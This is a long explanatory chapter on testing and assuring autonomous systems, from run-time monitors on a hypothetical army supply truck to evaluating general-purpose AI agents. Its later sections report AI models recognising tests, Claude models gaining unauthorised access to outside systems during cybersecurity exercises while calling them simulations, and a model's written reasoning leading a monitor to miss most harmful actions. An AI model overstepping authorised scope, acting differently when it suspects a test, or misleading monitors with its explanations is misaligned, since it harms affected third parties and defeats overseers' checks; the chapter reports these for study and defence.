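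Run-time assurance has three parts. A monitor compares the vehicle's state with a limit, a switching rule determines when to intervene, and a trusted backup then takes over. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that this separation lets designers build the main controller for performance and the safety mechanism for safety. The standards body ASTM International describes the architecture for aircraft in its standard practice F3269. With this architecture, the main controller can be a neural network that nobody has fully verified, as long as the other parts are simple enough to verify by conventional methods.

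Suppose the army wants to raise the truck's speed cap from 40 to 54 km/h, which is 15 m/s. The backup brakes at only 3 m/s², so that a full load of fuel does not shift, and the brakes take half a second to respond. The stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 15 \times 0.5 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 3} = 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 \text{ m}$$

If the monitor switches only when a person is 40 metres away, the truck hits them at about 20 km/h. Switching at 45 metres, the truck's stopping distance on level ground, is also too late in practice. A monitor that checks ten times a second may lose 1.5 metres between checks, and its distance sensor may be wrong by 2 metres. A person walking towards the truck at 1.5 m/s covers another 8 metres during the 5.5 seconds it takes to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch at about 57 metres. On a 10 percent downhill slope, which the truck's envelope allows,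 gravity cancels almost a third of the braking, and the stopping distance alone rises to about 63 metres.

Engineers pay for earlier switching with more needless stops, because at longer range more people will turn out to be standing safely beside the road. One way to reduce the conflict is to intervene gradually. The X-62A fighter tests described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* used this approach. The software repeatedly projects a backup manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, from the aircraft's current state and calculates the smallest margin $h$ to any limit along the way. It then gives the backup a share of control equal to

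$$\lambda = e^{-\beta h}$$

and leaves the rest to the pilot. If $\beta$ is 0.01 per foot, the backup has less than 1 percent of the control at a margin of 500 feet, 37 percent at 100 feet and all of it at zero. The mathematical guarantee rests on a simple argument. As long as the projected manoeuvre is safe from the present state, the aircraft always has a safe way out, and the backup takes full control before that stops being true.

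The guarantee applies to the engineers' model, which treats the aircraft as a single point and leaves out wind. In one test, the pilot pulled hard on the stick with the limit set at 4 g. The software never commanded more than 4 g, but the measured load briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responded with a delay. Engineers can allow for an error of that size by setting the software's limit slightly below the load the aircraft must not exceed.

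#### Designing the fallback

A backup is useful only if it works from every state in which the system might switch to it. For the truck, that includes being on a muddy slope with a full load and a dead radio. The backup must also leave the vehicle in a state it can safely stay in. If the truck stops on a blind bend, the next truck in the convoy may hit it. Its engineers might therefore have the backup drive slowly to a nearby straight stretch, but only if something other than the failed component can steer it there.

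Hobbs and colleagues distinguish a recovery backup, which only prevents a particular violation, from a reversionary backup, which can also finish the mission. Emergency braking is a recovery backup. A slow, rule-based driving program that follows the stored map would be a reversionary backup, because it could still deliver the fuel. A reversionary backup is more useful to the camp, but it needs much more testing because it has to do most of what the network does.

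The engineers also need a rule for returning control to the network. If the network regains control as soon as the road looks clear, the truck may lurch between braking and accelerating. Requiring the road to stay clear for five seconds would prevent most of this. Testers should deliberately trigger the fallback at awkward moments, because one that runs twice a year will otherwise get most of its testing in emergencies. The Department of Defense lists this extra verification among the drawbacks of run-time assurance, along with added complexity and computing time.

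### Evidence from fighter aircraft

The strongest operational evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system predicts a collision from the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored terrain map. At the last moment, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, unless the pilot overrides it.

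The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard manoeuvre, and the system began the recovery before the student woke up. The Air Force still uses the system, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician maintaining its components in March 2026.

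These are counts of individual rescues, not a comparison of similar aircraft with and without the system, but a rescue is hard to doubt when the pilot was unconscious. The laboratory's figure of 98 percent of such deaths prevented deserves less weight because it is an estimate of what the system can do.

A count of rescues also leaves out needless interventions, which could lead pilots to switch the system off. Air Combat Command therefore requires the system to prevent collisions but to activate only when necessary. Timing is critical because an F-16 in a 60-degree dive at 200 m/s loses nearly 500 metres of height during a 5 g recovery, plus 173 metres for every second before the recovery begins. Pulling up ten seconds early would be safe but would make low-level attack training impossible.

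Auto GCAS protects against human mistakes, but its design does not depend on who or what is flying, so it could also protect an aircraft flown by a neural network. It has two advantages over the truck: engineers can map mountains in advance because they do not move, and an aircraft near the ground can nearly always escape upwards. The system still cannot avoid an obstacle missing from its map.

### When the monitor depends on the detector

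A braking monitor that gets its distances from the detector can't react to people the detector misses. The truck's limit on crowds has the same weakness, because only the detector can check it. If the detector misses one person in 1,000, the truck fails to brake for that person, however carefully engineers verified the monitor. The monitor prevents only collisions caused by bad steering or late braking.

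A separate radar can catch people the detector misses. If the detector misses one person in 1,000, the radar misses one in 100, and their failures are independent, both miss only one person in 100,000. Independence is doubtful for someone lying in the road, who covers few pixels in the camera image and may also return a weak radar echo. If the radar misses half of the people the detector misses, the combined rate is one in 2,000. The combined rate therefore depends on how often the radar fails when the detector has already failed, which may be much higher than the radar's average failure rate.

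Having two layers, the detector and the radar, can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. At 95 percent confidence, 299 encounters without a miss show that the detector misses at most 1 percent of people. Another 59 encounters in which the detector fails and the radar succeeds show, at the same confidence, that the radar misses at most 5 percent of the people the detector misses. Together, the two results support a combined miss rate of at most one in 2,000 with at least 90 percent confidence. A direct test would need about 4,600 encounters without a miss to support the same claim.

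Those 59 encounters are hard to find because a detector that misses fewer than 1 percent of people rarely produces them. The testers could search stored footage for scenes in which the detector failed and restage them with the radar running. The result would apply to similar scenes, but not to failures that nobody has found yet.

Engineers can also use the radar's detection range to set the speed cap. Suppose tests show that the radar reliably detects a standing adult at 30 metres. With the backup's gentle braking, the truck can stop within that distance from at most 12 m/s (43 km/h). At the present cap of 40 km/h it needs 26 metres on level ground, which leaves 4 metres for all the errors listed above. At the 54 km/h the army has requested, the radar cannot prevent a collision, so the truck would rely entirely on the detector beyond 30 metres. I would refuse the request unless the truck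 gets a better independent sensor.

### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

Because the detector fails more often on unfamiliar images, engineers may add a second program, called an out-of-distribution detector, to look for them. It might measure how far a new image lies from the training images in the network's internal calculations, or check whether several networks disagree about the image. When the distance or disagreement passes a threshold, the truck slows down or calls for help.

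The difficulty is that unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is outside the envelope. The alarm catches 95 percent of these and wrongly goes off for 1 percent of ordinary inputs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is correct is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0094$$

or slightly less than 1 percent. In a million inputs, 100 are outside the envelope, and the alarm catches 95 of them. It also goes off for 9,999 ordinary inputs. To make half of the alarms correct, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to about 0.01 percent without losing sensitivity.

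For a camera that records 30 frames a second, a 1 percent false-alarm rate means a false alarm about every three seconds. Engineers can require several alarms in a row, but consecutive frames are so similar that an ordinary shadow may set off all of them. A truck could not reach the camp if it stopped at every alarm, but it could make a milder response, such as slowing from 40 to 30 km/h, more often. The alarm also helps engineers choose which images people should label. In this example, one flagged image in 106 is unfamiliar, compared with one in 10,000 overall, so labellers who work from flagged images find unfamiliar ones about 94 times as fast.

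The 95 percent sensitivity may also not hold in operation, because it comes from tests on a chosen set of unfamiliar images. An alarm that detects snow and night scenes may miss a man with a mattress. An enemy who tests disguises against the truck will keep those that get past the detector without setting off the alarm.

A system can also fail on familiar inputs. Hobbs and colleagues gave their satellite a watchdog, a statistical model that uses the neural network's internal activity to predict how well the network will perform. During the flight, the satellite stopped pointing within 30 degrees of its target after about 1,250 seconds because it had to turn away from the Sun. The predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes earlier. The watchdog's separate score for unfamiliar inputs stayed low throughout, so an alarm based only on that score would have given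 no warning. A single event with a known cause is too little evidence to show how often the watchdog is right.

### Checking a drone's search plans

A plan can keep a vehicle within every physical limit and still be bad. For example, a search drone might fly safely to a forest that the missing person could not have reached. In *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations*, Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) propose an outside check on such decisions, which they call a cognition envelope. The check is external because an AI model reviewing its own plan may repeat its original mistake.

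In one system for finding missing people, an AI model examines a photograph of a possible clue, such as a dropped mitten, assesses whether it is relevant and proposes areas to search. A separate program estimates where the missing person is likely to be. For each small area of the map, it multiplies a measure of how easily the person could have reached that area in the time available by a measure of how strongly features such as trails attract lost people. The envelope compares the proposed areas with the others on the map and accepts the plan, rejects it or alerts a human operator. A second check limits how much time and battery power the plan can use.

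The researchers wrote ten search scenarios, half based on real cases, and tested each with seven variations and five elapsed times, for a total of 350 tests. The AI model judged the relevance of clues correctly in 57 of 60 cases. It missed three relevant clues and rejected all ten irrelevant ones. Rejecting all ten supports a claim of only about 74 percent reliability under the zero-failure formula.

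The envelope then checked 360 search plans:

| Location of the clue | Accepted | Sent to an operator | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the likely search area | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| In a remote place | 26% | 30% | 44% |

The envelope clearly responds to distance, which the researchers identified as one of the main obstacles to approval, along with elapsed time and barriers such as rivers. But the table does not show how often its decisions were right. A mitten found far away may be the clue the searchers need, and rejecting the plan would then be a serious mistake. Measuring accuracy would require cases with a known outcome, including where rescuers eventually found the person. The operators would also be busy, since more than two in five plans needed review even when the clue was nearby.

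In a second version, the program updated its map after each relevant clue before checking the plan, and approvals rose for both groups. This is sensible if the clue is real, but the same AI model decides which clues are relevant. If it mistakes a stranger's hat for the missing person's, the map shifts towards the hat and the program becomes more likely to approve a search there. The program is therefore no longer fully independent of the model, just as a braking monitor is not fully independent of the detector if it gets its distances from it. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues recognise that overlapping evidence can cause this kind of confirmation bias. They also note that they have not yet tested the complete system in the field or compared it with a model that reviews its own plans.

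### Which claims still depend on the learned component

Once the truck has a speed limiter, a map check, a radar and an alarm for unfamiliar images, its safety case can separate the claims that depend on the detector from those that do not.

| Claim | What it depends on | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The truck stays below 40 km/h | Wheel sensors and brakes | A faulty sensor |
| It stays on the surveyed route | Satellite receiver, stored map and steering backup | False satellite signals |
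| It stops for a standing adult at least 30 m ahead | Radar and brakes | Less friction than the monitor assumes |
| It stops for someone lying in the road | Obstacle detector | Any such person the detector misses |
| It slows down in unfamiliar scenes | Alarm for unfamiliar images | A new kind of scene that resembles the training images |

Engineers can support the first three claims with formulas, conventional software checks and a manageable number of live runs. Retraining the detector doesn't affect this evidence, as long as the monitor and the backup use none of its output. The claim about someone lying in the road needs new tests after every retraining. The alarm may need them too, because it may use the detector's internal calculations, which retraining changes.

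The army can depend less on the detector by changing how it uses the truck. On a fenced road with guards at both ends, few people will lie in the truck's path, so the safety argument can rest mostly on the radar and speed limiter. On an open road past a village, the safety of a child who has fallen over still depends on the neural network.

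## Agents built on general-purpose models

Suppose the depot that runs the supply truck also buys an agent to plan its deliveries. The agent is built on a general-purpose language model, which was trained on a vast range of text instead of on examples of this job. A surrounding program gives the model tools to read stock records, weather reports and messages from the camp, to assign trucks, and to approve routes. An officer types "Keep the camp supplied this weekend, and stay off the river road if it looks bad", and the agent works out the steps.

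Armed forces want to use such agents for more consequential work. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how much confidence current test methods can justify in agents that help commanders direct their forces.

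### An envelope for instructions in words

The truck's envelope limits rain to 2.5 mm an hour, but no unit measures how bad a road "looks" or how far apart two instructions are. Replacing "if" with "unless" in the officer's order reverses its meaning. Testers therefore can't space their test points evenly and infer what happens in between.

The possible actions also multiply. With six tools and a task of 15 steps, there are $6^{15}$, or about 470 billion, possible sequences of tool calls, not counting what the agent writes in each call. The truck's testers handled the large number of conditions by grouping them into levels. Richard and colleagues show how grouping can fail for an agent's actions. In their example, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas and, an hour before the main attack begins, moving the unit that screens it. A tester who sorts actions by type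 would put both under "reassign a unit" and try only one, perhaps the harmless one.

The agent also chooses some of its own inputs. If testers change the weather in a trial, the agent may consult different reports, so they can't easily tell whether the weather or the reports changed the plan. A report may contain text that the model treats as an order. If the agent keeps notes from one shift to the next, its behaviour can change even though the model's parameters stay frozen. For example, the relieving officer may inherit a note that the river road is closed, with no sign of whether someone reported this or the agent guessed it.

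### Ten claims and their gaps

Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 mostly American, British and NATO documents. They found eight assumptions behind these practices, including that repeated trials come from a stable process and that tests of the parts are a guide to the whole. Agents weaken all eight. The researchers conclude that the documented methods cannot support broad claims about a whole system, but that testers may be able to support ten narrower ones as the methods mature:

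| Claim | What testers would have to show | Candidate methods | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded mission envelope | The agent merits trust in a stated role and context | Scenarios sampled from a declared domain | Military operations are hard to describe in advance, and enemies interfere |
| Trajectory-grounded correctness | They can recognise an unsafe plan even if the result looks fine | Checks on each step and on the order of steps | Costly labelling and unreliable automated judges |
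| Executable constraints | A checker compares high-consequence actions with rules before they happen | Rule languages, formally verified policies | A goal in ordinary language is vaguer than a provable rule |
| Discrimination | They can tell a real change in behaviour from random variation | Repeated runs, monitoring of actions | Good averages can hide local instability |
| Diagnosis | They can trace a change to its source and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replayed runs, trials with altered memories | Logs show what was involved but not what caused the change |
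| Correction | A correction reaches everything that depends on the error, in time | Tests of rollback and deletion | Harm can build up before every copy changes |
| Composition | Evidence about single agents also holds for the team | Trials of different team structures, simulated attacks on the whole team | No public standard procedure |
| Interfaces | They can observe and characterise the messages between agents | Distorted messages, structured handovers | Handover standards are still emerging |
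| Attribution and propagation | They can find where a failure began and how it spread | Planted faults, independent checks at handovers | Well-formed but false content passes the checks |
| Emergence | They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the team | Monitoring for deteriorating behaviour | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

The method for the bounded mission envelope borrows the operational design domain (ODD) from automated driving, so developers claim coverage only of the domain they declared. A depot, for example, could declare that its agent plans only daylight runs to one camp, with up to eight trucks, for officers of one unit. This declaration is useful because it lets anyone see that a request to plan an evacuation falls outside the domain. But it covers countless wordings of each request, just as "light rain" in a driving ODD covers countless camera images.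 Testers can sample the instructions that officers type, though an officer under fire may phrase them differently.

Trajectory-grounded correctness means judging the agent's whole sequence of actions. If the fuel arrives on time because the agent approved a route without authority, a test of the result alone would miss the violation. A rule such as "an officer's approval comes before dispatch" would catch it, however the agent worded its plan. If testers cannot write a rule, they may ask another language model to grade the record. In the first comparison with expert judgements, no model used as a judge did well on every type of task. Verdicts can also change when testers reword the grading instructions without changing their meaning. Richard and colleagues therefore consider these judges better suited to exploration and triage than to certification.

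Discrimination requires many runs from the same starting point, because small errors add up. If each of 20 steps has a 98 percent chance of being right, independently, the whole task succeeds only 67 percent of the time ($0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$). Real steps aren't independent, since each one feeds the next, so testers have to measure complete runs instead of multiplying the success rates of individual steps.

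Teams of agents are harder to test. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that, for seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs. They also cite an experiment in which a malicious user got unsafe results 43 percent of the time by using two models together, but less than 3 percent of the time with either model alone. Separate approvals for two agents are therefore weak evidence that they are safe together.

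The paper infers the weaknesses from documents describing agents and methods, without testing any agent. Many of the candidate methods remain unvalidated in command and control. The largest gap the paper identifies is whether a human can supervise such a system effectively, which it does not assess.

### What acquisition policy says about envelopes

The depot agent would probably reach the army through the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for acquiring software. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an imaginary AI programme through the pathway's planning phase. The programme's product combines camera, radar and intelligence data to recommend targets to a human operator. Doing the same for a conventional programme that plans fuel-efficient flights helped them separate gaps specific to AI from general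 weaknesses of the pathway. They rated the policy's support for the AI programme in five areas as explicit, partial or absent.

Only testing received an explicit rating, because of supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Lugo and Davis find the core documents "less specific" about characterising an operating envelope and about acceptance criteria for behaviour that varies between runs. A programme office that overlooks the supplement may use tests designed for software that behaves the same way on every run. For the depot agent, this could mean one run per requirement. An agent that sends a truck down a closed road in one run out of 20 would pass that test 95 percent of the time.

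One analyst assigned all the ratings. The hypothetical targeting system is also narrower than a general-purpose agent. Buyers of such an agent would probably find even less guidance, because the Pentagon's detailed manual on operational testing excludes generative AI.

### When a model can recognise a test

Flight tests, covering arrays and the zero-failure formula all rely on the assumption, which few testers state, that a system behaves the same under test as in use if the conditions are the same. This holds for brakes on a test track. The truck's detector can respond to something peculiar to the track, such as the recovery vehicle, but testers can move the vehicle. A general-purpose model can infer that it is in a test from many small clues, such as an implausible name or a suspiciously tidy scenario, and act differently as a result. None of the eight assumptions in the command-and-control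 paper addresses this possibility.

Models' ability to recognise tests has been a practical concern since at least October 2025, when Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so. The news site Forkast reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research found signs of such recognition in 41.1 percent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, when the model reasoned at length.

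How much evidence testers lose depends on which trials the agent recognises as tests, as well as on that percentage. Suppose the depot agent completes 300 trials without a failure, and 41 percent of them are uninformative because the agent recognised the test. If the remaining 177 are representative, they still support a claim of 98.3 percent reliability, compared with 99 percent for all 300. They may not be representative, because a scenario in which the agent could do serious harm probably looks more staged than a routine delivery. The testers may therefore lose the trials they need most.

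#### Real systems mistaken for simulations

A model can also mistake reality for a test. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same evidence one piece at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the original model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

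The other models made different mistakes. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped when it discovered its error but usually continued when researchers reran the episode. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also treated outside systems as part of the exercise, though it tried several times to abandon the task.

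Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that looked partly simulated and partly real and that could not be solved within the permitted scope. As with the truck's recovery vehicle, nobody had listed those conditions as test factors.

Researchers at Anthropic then built a simulated version of the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all the harmful runs, the model regarded at least part of the situation as fake, this time correctly. The figures therefore do not measure how often the models would do harm in a situation they believed was real.

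A simple formula shows why the error can go either way. Let $t$ be the share of cases that a model takes for a test, $f_T$ its failure rate in those cases, and $f_R$ its failure rate when it takes the situation to be real. Its overall failure rate is

$$F = t f_T + (1-t) f_R$$

Suppose the depot agent believes it is being tested in 90 percent of trials but in only 5 percent of real situations. If it fails 0.1 percent of the time when it believes it is being tested and 2 percent of the time otherwise, the failure rate is about 0.3 percent in trials and 1.9 percent in use. If the agent is instead less careful when it believes it is being tested, and the two failure rates are swapped, the failure rate is about 1.8 percent in trials and 0.2 percent in use. Running more trials of the same kind would reduce the random error in the trial rate but would not close the gap between trials and use.

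### Limiting permissions instead of behaviour

One reply is to define the envelope by what the agent can do. The depot agent might have permission to read four named sources and assign up to six trucks a day, all on surveyed routes that an officer has approved. It would have no tool for sending messages outside the depot or raising the trucks' speed limit. A separate program would check every tool call before carrying it out, and would block the assignment of a seventh truck regardless of what the officer typed or what the model inferred about its surroundings.

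Testers can support that claim with conventional methods, because the checker receives a few structured fields instead of free text. Richard and colleagues describe designs in which engineers formally verify a policy before deployment, so the checker only has to compare each proposed action with that policy. As with the run-time monitors on the truck, evidence about the checker remains valid when developers replace the model.

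Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage it can do but doesn't make its plans good. It could still send all six trucks down an approved road into an ambush that the camp's messages had warned about. Two permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together, such as reading intelligence reports and writing to an outside contractor. If the agent has 12 permissions, a reviewer can check all 66 pairs in an afternoon, but larger combinations soon become too numerous to check.

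The 2026 incidents also show how such an envelope can fail. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if that isolation had worked. Testers should therefore try the forbidden actions themselves before each run, for example by attempting an outside connection, instead of trusting a configuration file or a sentence in the model's instructions. They should also make sure the agent can reach only what it is authorized to use, because Opus 4.7 took its ability to reach a company as a sign that the exercise included that company.

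Some limits need judgement, such as "do nothing destructive that the officer did not intend". Anthropic uses a learned classifier to screen proposed actions in its coding product. When tested on records of three of the incidents, it would have denied 66 percent of the actions in one, 55 percent in another and 7 percent in the third. The third may have looked too much like a legitimate exercise, a weakness that a fixed limit of six trucks doesn't have.

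### Testing in settings close to use

Another reply is to make tests so similar to real work that the model has little by which to recognise them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecasts misbehaviour from a simulated deployment that used the company's internal coding traffic. The depot could do something similar by giving its agent each day's real requests and recording its tool calls without carrying them out. This would cover ordinary requests in their true proportions, including wordings that no tester would invent.

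Shadow testing, in which an officer makes the actual decisions, covers rare events poorly because a test run during a quiet month includes no ambushes. It is also poor at testing long tasks, because the agent never has to deal with the results of its own earlier decisions. If the agent would have sent four trucks on Monday but the officer sent two, Tuesday's stock records reflect the officer's decision.

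Letting the agent act for real would solve that problem but put other people at risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where it took a series of unauthorised actions. For the depot agent, a safer compromise would be to carry out real orders with empty trucks on a closed road, though an agent that reads the cargo records may notice that the trucks are empty.

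Developers can also build a test from a known failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, informed by an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is strong evidence of improvement in that situation. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

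### Inspecting the model's internal activity

Testers can also look for evidence of how the model understood its situation. The easiest source is the reasoning it writes before acting, but this is unreliable. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) first described three of the incidents. The company then considered them closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly described the internet as a simulation. By September, it had decided that it should not have based such strong claims about the models' beliefs on their own statements.

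A model's explanation of its actions can also mislead automated monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when its input included the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when its input included only the actions, their results and the instructions. A monitor should therefore also judge the actions without the model's explanation.

Researchers can analyse a model's internal calculations as well as its written reasoning. In the Mythos 5 incident, this analysis provided what Anthropic describes as weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state. Such analysis may help explain a suspicious result, but it can't yet confirm that a model believed a test was real.

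An experiment on apparent realism provides firmer evidence. Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record and edited the evidence in front of it. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The depot's testers could add how real the situation looks to their list of factors and run the same request at several levels of realism. If the agent's failure rate changes with realism, they should not apply an average from staged trials to the supply road. If the rate stays the same, they have some reason to trust the trials, but only across the levels of realism they managed to create.

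## Deciding to field, and what reopens the decision

An army officer now has to decide whether the supply truck may drive to the camp. The testers have scores on withheld images, 300 live encounters, a partly validated simulator and a set of run-time limits, but no single result is enough to decide. The decision also depends on the alternative. If the truck stays in the depot, soldiers will keep driving crewed lorries on the same road, where an enemy may ambush them.

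### An assurance case for the truck

An assurance case is a structured argument like the road regulators' safety case, but it can support any claim about a system, not only one about safety. The Department of Defense recommends assurance cases in its autonomy guidebook. The writers of an assurance case start with a top claim and divide it into smaller ones until tests or analysis can support each one. They should also record what could still make each claim false.

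For the truck, the top claim might be that, within its written envelope and at up to 40 km/h, it is no more dangerous to people on the road than a crewed lorry. In this invented case, six claims support it:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The envelope describes the road | A month of footage, traffic counts | Other seasons, new markets |
| The truck keeps to its route and speed limit | Checks of conventional software, live runs | False satellite signals |
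| The detector reports people in time | Withheld images, 300 live encounters without a miss | Up to one miss in 100, people lying down, unlisted conditions |
| The radar catches most people the detector misses | 59 restaged detector failures | Failures nobody has found yet |
| Each fallback leaves the truck somewhere safe | Deliberate triggers on a closed road | Smoke at an ambush site |
| The unit notices when conditions change | Operational trial with depot staff | Complacency after quiet months |

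Doubts about individual claims add up. Suppose reviewers give each of six claims a 5 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one claim is wrong is $1 - 0.95^6$, or about 26 percent.

The claim about the detector is the weakest. In the live runs that validated the simulator, the detector first reported people lying down in clear air from 36 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 6 metres. At 40 km/h it has to report them from at least 40 metres, which it would fail to do in about three runs in four. The truck might still stop in time, but only by using up its safety margin. At 20 km/h the detector needs only 13 metres, which it would achieve in nearly every such run. The evidence therefore supports a different top claim from the one the programme wanted.

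People who write an assurance case usually work for an organisation that wants approval, so they may look mainly for evidence that favours approval. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because its compilers assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. One protection is to pay somebody outside the programme to try to refute each claim.

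### Four possible decisions

The officer can withhold the truck or field it as proposed, within a smaller envelope, or under supervision. The results for people lying down are a good reason not to field it as proposed yet.

A smaller envelope might cap the speed at 20 km/h everywhere. On a 30-kilometre route, this lengthens each trip from 45 to 90 minutes, which gives an enemy more time to attack. The truck also has to drive the streets between the depot gate and the surveyed road to reach its envelope, and the army needs a rule for those streets. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes a similar rule, which keeps certain automated vehicles off local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, except on the way to their operational design domain (ODD).

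Supervision helps only if the supervisor can act in time. Suppose a remote operator watches the truck's video, and the radio delay and human reaction together take 2.5 seconds. Including the distance covered during that delay, the truck needs about 22 metres to stop from 20 km/h with the backup's gentle braking, and 54 metres from 40 km/h. An operator who spots a person 40 metres ahead can prevent the collision only at the lower speed. Operators also tire of watching a machine that rarely makes mistakes.

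The officer should withhold the truck if the evidence supports only an envelope too small to be useful. They should also state what new evidence would change the decision, because crewed convoys carry risks too.

### What reopens the decision

The officer's approval covers one version of the truck in one set of conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testing to keep pace with the development of the AI model and to continue after fielding. The amount of retesting depends on which evidence a change affects:

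| Change | Evidence that mostly survives | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Brakes, radar, route and speed limits | Every task the truck may do, on unused images and in some live runs |
| New camera | Brakes, radar, speed limits | As for retraining, plus hardware tests and simulator validation |
| Drift in conditions on the road | Results for conditions that still occur | New or more frequent conditions |
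| New mission | Results for rows of the envelope that stay the same | Every row that differs, and the fallbacks |
| Learning during use | Only components that don't use the detector's output | The detector, continually |

#### Retraining

Testers can run the old and new detectors on the same images to see which misses retraining fixed and which it introduced. Suppose the old detector misses 100 people in 10,000 images and the new one misses 80, because it finds 50 of those 100 but misses 30 people the old one found. If 20 of those 30 are lying in the road, retraining has made the detector better on average but possibly worse in a situation where a miss is especially dangerous. The testers should examine all 30 images and restage some of the scenes live.

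#### Data drift

Data drift is a change in a model's inputs after fielding, while the model stays the same. Suppose 10 percent of the people in the truck's tests carried a load that hid their outline. Depot staff check 400 people in this month's stored images and find 60 with such loads, or 15 percent. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so the mix of people on the road has almost certainly changed.

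A rise in the detector's errors is harder to spot. If its miss rate increases from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, a sample of 400 people still has a 67 percent chance of containing no misses. The unit should therefore monitor both the conditions and the errors.

#### Learning during use

If 100 trucks each keep learning from their own deliveries, the army will soon have 100 different detectors, none of which matches the one it tested. The manual requires testers to characterise how a system's behaviour changes as it learns, but they cannot repeat 300 live encounters after every delivery.

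The army could instead let the trucks collect images while their detectors stay frozen. Engineers would retrain one detector on all the images, test it and release it to the whole fleet. The trucks would adapt more slowly, but each test result would apply to all of them.

### Change plans agreed in advance

If every retrained model needs a completely new approval, developers may leave a known fault in place to avoid the paperwork. Some regulators therefore approve a plan for future changes together with the original product.

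The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to medical devices in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what harm they could do. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The EU AI Act has a related rule for high-risk systems that keep learning. Changes that the provider specified in advance and that were part of the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment.

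Aviation and defence regulators have been more cautious. EASA treats each new version as a separate change. The Pentagon's directive does not specify how much an approved weapon's algorithms may change before it needs a new senior review, and a plan agreed in advance could set that limit.

The truck's plan might allow engineers to retrain the detector on new images from the same camera and road. They could release the retrained detector if it passed a test on withheld images that had not been used before, was not measurably worse than the old one in any of the 16 combinations of posture and distance, and handled every failure found so far. A new camera or mission would require a new decision.

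Such a plan works best for small, foreseeable changes. It also needs a steady supply of new withheld images, because each failed attempt makes the old ones less independent. Waymo's recent experience suggests that even a well-tested correction can perform worse than expected on the road.

### Waymo's record on city streets

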